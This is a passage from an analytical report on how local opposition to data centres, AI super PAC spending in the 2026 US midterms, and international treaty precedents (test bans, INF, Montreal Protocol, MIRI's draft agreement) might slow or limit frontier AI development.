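The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for the second quarter of 2026.

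These totals are rough. For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro counted about $130 billion of cancellations, twice as much as Relae. A few very large projects can also distort a quarter's total. S&P Global reports that 20 projects accounted for about $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of that year's total. Projects are delayed much more often than they are blocked. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch classed only $18 billion as blocked.

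Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway. Heatmap Pro's data suggest that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026, but estimating the effect of that resistance requires knowing what share of uncontested projects they also cancelled. The 11 rejections and bans in Relae's count are better evidence that resistance stopped projects than the five withdrawals, because a developer may withdraw when it runs short of money or tenants.

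The effect of local opposition is clearer in individual cases. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council unanimously blocked a small data centre less than two weeks after the public learned of it, and more than 300 people crowded a meeting in a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed in October never to build data centres on a former campus it had bought for $427 million in Loudoun County, Virginia. That defeat was more surprising because data centres pay for about 39% of the county's budget. Opposition failed in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

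### Moratoria, and the Texas pause

More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned data centres or paused their construction. East Fishkill, New York, passed a three-year moratorium in June 2026 after residents learned of a proposed one-gigawatt data centre. On 3 November, voters approved limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these measures last only 180 days or apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The 25-megawatt limits would still exclude any site big enough to train a frontier model. In Sunbury, Ohio, a 25-megawatt limit blocks a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

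New York became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the state had 30 applications pending and that at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium. CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* reports that Maryland's governor chose a standard review process instead, although Baltimore County extended its own moratorium through 2027.

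The Texas pause was potentially much larger. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid (Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He stopped approvals of new connections during the audit. Developers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most the grid had ever supplied at once. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres could face delays, but many other projects fell outside the order.

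In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) cites two campaign groups as saying that within days the regulator had sent out preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the same groups also noticed some construction permits related to data centres going through, and that the regulator then said it had suspended them.

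Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November, and on 16 November the regulator resumed normal reviews, ending the freeze on environmental permits after eight weeks. An audit was supposed to justify ending the freeze, but according to Scripps News, the grid operator had only finished collecting information about the effects on communities and would not report its findings until 10 December. The first permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium after she takes office in January.

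### Why people oppose data centres

Few of these campaigns are about losing control to AI. Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, says people bring up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on a door. Capital B also traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site. In East Fishkill, a farmer whose aquifer has run dry in the past worried about water. A Politico poll cited by Uptime Institute (2026) found that support for a local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills.

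Opponents of data centers come from both parties. By March 2026, Data Center Watch had counted 833 active groups in 49 states, up from 396 three months earlier. Some energy commentators accuse national environmental funders of paying for groups that look local. But a campaign can have both outside help and local support. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, lawyers from Conserve Ohio drafted the ballot measure, and residents collected enough signatures to qualify it, with 17 to spare.

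These motives make the movement large, but they also let developers overcome opposition by paying communities. New York's pause has already led the state to recommend that developers pay the community $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion or more, so the payment would add about 2%. A trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta prefers Hochul's approach to a stricter bill that the legislature passed. In Pennsylvania, developers offered households $10,000 each, according to a resident quoted in UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

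Such a deal may satisfy a neighbour who wants lower bills and a quieter cooling system, but it would offer nothing to someone who fears displacement by AI. That person would also struggle to use the same legal tools. A zoning board can usually consider noise, traffic and water, but a developer could easily challenge a refusal that was based on what its models might one day do.

### Whether this slows frontier AI

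Heatmap Pro's $260 billion of cancellations is roughly 9% of the American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* gives a total of about $3 trillion for those projects. The cancellations are also more than a third of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital investment in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The first comparison is fairer because the $725 billion is one year's spending by four companies, while the cancelled projects belonged to many developers, who would have paid for them over several years.

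Even 9% may overstate the loss, because developers propose more sites than they need. The chair of the Texas utility regulator said in June that much of the demand in the state's queue would never arrive, and a state law now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests. Suppose a developer needs one site and proposes three, each with an independent 50% chance of cancellation. Opponents will stop half of the proposals on average, but the developer will lose all three only one time in eight. A statewide moratorium threatens the developer more than three separate town councils do, because it could stop every site at once.

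Most cancellations also come before construction starts, according to Uptime Institute, so the developer can usually spend the money elsewhere. Other things are often scarcer than land. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate that 30% to 50% of the data centres due in 2026 would open late, with causes including opposition, power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. A contractor quoted by Construction Dive (2026) says electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. If a company is short of transformers or chips, cancelling one of its sites may only mean that it uses the ones it has at another.

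Opposition could still cause some delay. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that American data centres will need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. At that rate of growth, a lasting 10% shortfall would set the country back a little over three months. The delay in computing power would be shorter, because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. American banks have also started to check for local support before they lend, which could discourage projects that never appear in counts of cancellations.

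Frontier developers would probably feel a shortage last, because they could reserve their computers for training new models and raise prices or limit use for customers. It might therefore slow the spread of AI through companies and public offices, which would help a little against gradual disempowerment but less against a takeover. The National Law Review expects rents at existing data centres to rise, which would benefit the companies that already have them.

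**Relocation.** A developer that loses one site can try another town, and counts of cancelled projects do not show how many did so. Moving abroad is also difficult because residents there object too. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, and that residents of one Seoul district had protested for 172 days by mid-August. Governments that face little organised local opposition may be more welcoming. The United Arab Emirates is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If frontier training moved there, campaigners would have delayed it only slightly and would lose most of their influence over it.

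Developers can also avoid the grid by generating their own power. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own supply, such as a Microsoft data centre that Chevron will power without a grid connection. This gets around a freeze on connections, but gas turbines still need air permits, and their pollution gives neighbours another reason to object.

### How AI differs from crops and reactors

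European governments could refuse GM crops without worrying that a rival would overpower them, but many officials believe that AI will decide which country is strongest. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to offer public land for data centres, and town councils have much less say over that land. Nuclear power shows how much such strategic concerns could matter. France kept building reactors partly because it wanted to depend less on imported oil, and protests against civil reactors never made the nuclear powers give up their weapons.

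Governments may also step in when private companies refuse to support a technology. American insurers would not take on the full risk of a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money beyond what private insurance covered. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. If enough insurers excluded it, companies might use AI less, but a government that considered AI essential could cover the risk itself.

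AI has no equivalent of the supermarkets either. A few chains decided what most British shoppers could buy, and they could drop GM ingredients without anyone missing them. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week because they find them useful, and when some boycotted ChatGPT, many of them switched to Claude.

Crops and power stations also have to be near the people they affect. When Austria refused to switch on its reactor, it gave up the electricity and avoided the risk of an accident at that plant. The people of Sunbury can keep out a data centre, but they can't keep out AI systems that run in data centres elsewhere, and an AI takeover would affect them wherever it began.

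Training a frontier model takes a site too large to hide, so opponents have months or years to object. Running the finished model takes far fewer computers, and anyone who has a copy can make more. European inspectors could test soya shipments for inserted genes, but there is no similar inspection for models that people download. Local opposition can therefore prevent a dangerous model only if it succeeds before the training run.

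## Elections and campaign money

Donors can use elections to change who sits in a legislature, or to influence sitting legislators by rewarding those who help them and threatening those who don't. Threatening legislators can be much cheaper than replacing them. If a group spends $10 million to defeat one legislator and forty others each drop a bill in response, it has paid $250,000 per dropped bill. The threat works as long as the others believe the money caused the defeat, even if it didn't.

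*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs of 2026 as copies of Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been sceptical of crypto. Both lost. In 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted.

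### Two networks with money from the AI industry

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

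Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later that year to support candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main organisation. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future.

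| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals, from NDTV Profit, add up to about $117 million, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is probably spending the tracker leaves out. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and political groups often run issue advertisements that do not ask people to vote for anyone.

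Critics of both networks object that two parts of the AI industry were arguing with each other through candidates. Anthropic sells much the same product as OpenAI, and it may find safety rules easier to comply with than smaller rivals do. Neither network asks for a halt to frontier development, so a candidate who wanted one had no reason to expect help from either. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election work. But if Anthropic's money covers an organisation's other costs, the organisation can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

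Public First's defenders can answer that Leading the Future would otherwise have faced little organised opposition, and that laws such as New York's RAISE Act also bind Anthropic. This is a fair defence of Public First's demands, but it is still a problem that a company can influence which legislators will write its rules.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's state assembly, ran for an open seat in Congress in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would in effect choose its representative. The super PAC Leading the Future began advertising against him in December 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Some of its later ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. Manhattan Democrats could dislike him for that job whatever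 they thought about AI safety.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. About 90,000 people voted in the district's contested primary in 2022. At that turnout, the two networks would have spent more than $250 per voter.

The side backing Bores lost despite spending nearly twice as much as the opposing side. Lasher had advantages besides the industry's spending, including the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, his former boss. Bores still blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and many reports describe the race as the industry's biggest success of the year.

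It is also unclear what would have happened without Leading the Future's spending. Bores would presumably have done better if Public First had still spent $15 million. But Public First existed largely to counter Leading the Future, and might otherwise have spent far less on him. He would then have been a little-known state legislator with fewer advertisements for and against him and much less press coverage, so the AI money as a whole could even have helped him.

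The outcome of the race did little for Leading the Future's policy goals, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The $8 million makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, but it also hurt the group in ways it probably didn't expect. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

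The two sides still draw opposite lessons. On election night in November, Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that the industry's money had beaten him. Both could be true if voters did not know in June who was paying for the advertisements but had found out by November. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised any "failed candidate" who is serious about regulation to build a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

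### Why a win rate is not an effect

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these percentages mostly reflect which candidates each group chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had 41 when NDTV Profit counted, with two of its races still undecided. Democrats later won at least one of those two, the Mississippi Senate seat, where Leading the Future had backed the Republican.

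Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in races that its candidates were expected to win. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

Spending on a safe seat can still make sense before the primary. In a solidly Republican district, the winner of the Republican primary usually goes to Congress, and a few hundred thousand dollars goes further there because fewer people vote in it. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future chose such districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa for this reason. But the super PAC also backed primary favourites, including Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma whom President Trump had already endorsed.

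White's *Election results* combines AI and crypto spending on the primaries for 88 seats. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because donors spent most heavily on races where the other side had a real chance.

Money can also look harmful when donors send it to candidates who are already in trouble. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Miller and colleagues, or $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Carson took the result as proof that supporting data centres can't help a candidate. But most of the money arrived in the last weeks, when Graham's seat already looked endangered, so the result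 does not show that the money or her position on data centres caused her defeat.

The Republicans backed by Leading the Future in competitive House districts in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Aaron Flint, the Montana candidate. It is unclear whether that spending caused his loss, because Democrats won unexpected seats across the country that night, including many where Guardrails Alliance had spent nothing.

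Public First supported two winning candidates who had written AI laws as state legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Wiener won in San Francisco, where a conservative was never going to win. Rutinel won a Colorado district that a Republican had held, and Miller and colleagues say he made his record on AI central to his campaign. Both men will know more about AI law than most of their colleagues, which may matter more than their votes. It is not known whether either needed Public First's money to win.

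Public First's money may have made the most difference in North Carolina in March. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from one of Public First's super PACs.

### How little campaigns persuade

Researchers can avoid the problem of how donors choose candidates by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments. Its best estimate was that leaflets, phone calls and visits have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. Most voters already prefer one party, and one more leaflet rarely outweighs that preference. When campaigns contacted voters many months early, some changed their minds, but the effect had faded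 by election day.

Campaign contact had larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label, than in general elections. It also worked in a few general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who cared about it. In Oregon in 2008, for example, campaigners identified supporters of abortion rights and told them that their senator disagreed. A candidate who defended data centres in 2026 might have been open to the same kind of attack.

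Most of those experiments did not test television advertising, on which super PACs spend much of their money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed political advertisements to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed the share who intended to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to choose at random when and where to run about $2 million of advertising. His support rose considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

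Advertising probably affects results more in races for Congress than in races for president, because voters know less about the candidates. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found this pattern in American elections from 2000 to 2018. The AI networks could therefore have influenced a few close results, most plausibly in primaries. But there is little reason to think they changed the outcome in many of the 65 races they entered.

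### Whether AI decided the midterms

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats as of 6 November. Aronoff thinks opposition to data centres helped them to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district. Many candidates who campaigned against data centres won, including Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after the crypto industry spent heavily to remove him.

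Exit polls are the main evidence that the issue mattered more widely. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Campaigners often quote the combined figure of 56%. But voters could call several issues crucial, and more of them called other issues crucial than data centres.

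| Issue | Share of voters who called it "crucial" |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | More than half |
| Cost of living | Slightly fewer than for corruption |
| War with Iran | About one-third |
| Data centres | 23% |

The figures for corruption and the cost of living come from *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026), and the figure for Iran comes from *US midterm elections* (Sen, 2026). NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that several news organisations shared a single poll by the research firm SSRS, so similar findings from different broadcasters are not independent confirmation.

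News reports also describe the subject of the poll question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers", CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has "AI data centers", and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* has "AI and data centers". With any of these wordings, a voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried about losing human control could give the same answer. The poll also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, but that measures their opinion of AI rather than how important the issue is to them.

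The poll asked voters to pick the country's top issue from the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. AI wasn't an option, so the poll can't show how many voters would have picked it. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation. The staff may have underestimated an issue that grew over the summer.

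The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48% of those who opposed a data centre in their community planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates had been attacking data centres for months, and people often adopt the views of politicians they already like. The survey cannot distinguish voters won over by the issue from Democratic voters who adopted their candidates' position.

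CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centres before the election but lost. Voters had plenty of other reasons to vote against Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and about 4 in 10 voters said they wanted to "express opposition" to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most voters also thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse.

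Data centres could still have tipped some close races. If one in twenty of the voters who called the issue crucial switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, 1.15% of all voters would have switched, and the gap between the candidates would have moved by 2.3 points. A shift of that size would decide a handful of House seats, but the Democrats would have won their majority without it. The shift is also far smaller than the 18-point gap between the parties in South Carolina two years earlier.

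### Whether the money frightened anyone

Intimidation by super PACs is hard to measure, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of one has no reason to say so. The visible evidence suggests that Leading the Future frightened fewer people than it hoped. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in Florida's race for governor, later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". In NDTV Profit, the former Biden adviser Alex Jacquez predicts that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending.

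Donations can buy access to members of Congress. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. When the request described the group's attendees as donors rather than constituents, members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend. A group that has helped 41 members win their seats can probably get meetings with most of them. It may only need to ask them for a delay or a weaker clause, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

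### What the new majority says it will do

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, said after the election that protecting Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the majority. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology companies a large number of subpoenas. Foushee wants rules for chatbots and federal standards for generative AI. Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, emphasized preserving American innovation. Lori Trahan outlined a national law that would leave stronger state laws in place, which was one of the more detailed proposals from a member of the new majority by early December.

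Most of these statements concern jobs, children and the power of wealthy companies. Jon Ossoff came closer to the subject of displacement in his victory speech after winning re-election to the Senate in Georgia. He said technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction, but he did not say in that remark what law he would support.

The Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help, but passing a law is harder. With 54 senators, they need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for delaying a bill indefinitely. To override a veto by Trump, they need two-thirds of both chambers, which means 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour.

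## Reaching an international agreement

If Congress banned dangerous AI training, the ban would reach only developers under American control. A former software engineer at a San Francisco protest in November 2026 told the Greek news site enikos.gr that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

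Many campaigners conclude that only an agreement between states can prevent an AI takeover. Governments have signed declarations about AI since the Bletchley summit of 2023, but none lets one country enforce a limit on another's development of frontier AI.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign counterpart while bargaining at home with the people who must approve the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home the leader's "win-set". Two leaders can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

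The talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963 failed because there was no such overlap. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. They had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, and President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three and complained that he had struggled to get his own ministers to accept even that. The two sides then dropped underground tests from the ban, because they could detect the other kinds without inspections, and they had a treaty by August.

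A government's win-set is the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. Campaigners can widen it by winning over legislators whose votes the deal needs, or by making it politically damaging for a leader to return without a deal. Opponents can narrow it. Putnam noted that a narrow win-set can also help a leader bargain, because the leader can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing less. A campaign that leaves its own government desperate for any agreement may therefore get a worse one.

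An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so the Democrats could not approve one alone. A president can avoid this by signing an executive agreement, but a successor can easily drop it. In China, officials, generals and companies may limit what Xi Jinping can accept, but they do it in private, and foreign campaigners can hardly organise there. Scientists may have better access than campaigners. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista found that Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues helped persuade their government to accept several arms control measures.

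### The campaign against nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with far more force than its designers expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Over the next few years researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists in 1958, and an estimated 50,000 American women demonstrated against it on one day in November 1961. The nuclear powers had by then voluntarily halted tests from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed them in September 1961.

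Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave campaigners most of the credit for moving the president towards a treaty. The treaty fits his account, because it banned the tests that spread fallout, which people feared, and allowed underground ones. But the banned tests were also the ones that each side could detect without inspectors. Leaders also had their own reasons to want a treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China.

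The evidence that the campaign had influence is stronger for the period after the signing. Kennedy estimated that letters to Congress at first ran about fifteen to one against the treaty. A citizens' committee, set up with his encouragement, organised advertisements and supporters around the country. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Because fallout accumulates, the treaty still prevented much of the harm by ending open-air tests by the countries that had produced most of it. An agreement on AI might fail if two countries refused to join, since a takeover could begin with a single system.

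### The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for this "freeze" in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a vote on it. Even more people protested in western Europe against new American missiles. Neither movement got what it asked for at the time. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and NATO began deploying the missiles that year.

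In December 1987 President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors watching.

Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement, argues that they mattered a great deal, and quotes Reagan's former national security adviser saying that the White House saw the freeze as a serious political threat. Reagan's admirers instead credit the American missiles, because the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles only once it could trade them for American ones. Thomas Risse-Kappen (1991), in *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?*, found that explanation inadequate and gave much of the credit to new thinking in Moscow.

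Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains much better than protest does why the treaty came in 1987 instead of 1983. But protest may help explain the terms he accepted. In November 1981, after very large demonstrations in western Europe that autumn, Reagan had offered to abolish the missiles. Some of his officials reportedly liked the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. This is an encouraging precedent for campaigners who want company heads or presidents to promise a conditional pause. A leader who makes such a promise without expecting to have to keep it may find it awkward to withdraw if the other side accepts.

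But the missiles were a small share of each country's arsenal, so neither gave up much. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, partly because they had no ready substitute.

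British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American firms already faced rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face them too. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that when they signed, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole.

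Science gave governments a reason to restrict CFCs, consumer pressure led to the first restrictions in America, and substitutes weakened the industry's resistance. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The science on AI risk is disputed, and frontier models have no obvious substitute, although narrow systems could provide some of the same benefits.

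Montreal also shows that a treaty is much easier to enforce when cheating leaves a trace. In 2018 scientists measured an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Within a year others had traced much of it to eastern China, and after a crackdown the emissions fell. Anyone can sample the air for CFCs, but a secret AI training run releases nothing comparable.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed proposal of its kind. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the draft's fifteen articles. MIRI modelled the first article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which also inspired *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The nuclear treaty let five countries keep the weapons they had and mainly stopped others from acquiring them. MIRI's draft would require the two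 leading countries to give up work they are doing now, which is much harder to ask.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not exceed 10^24. OpenAI used more than 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, over ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

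Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Each H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could make little progress.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored training run. Members could demand inspections at short notice, punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, attack a facility that was developing superintelligence. A country could leave after a year's notice, during which the others could act to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

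Scher and colleagues also want to prohibit some research, although they think such bans are normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

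Some countries might never join, but MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or catch them. At present, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Verification would depend mainly on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few factories can make them.

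| What a country might hide | How well others could check |
|---|---|
| A new data centre large enough for frontier training | Fairly well, from satellite images and power use |
| Newly made advanced chips | Fairly well, while so few factories make them |
| Chips already sold | Poorly, until someone finds them |
| What the chips at a known site are doing | Partly, if inspectors can get at them; remote methods are at an early stage |
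| Research on better training methods | Poorly, through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Copies of a finished model | Hardly at all |

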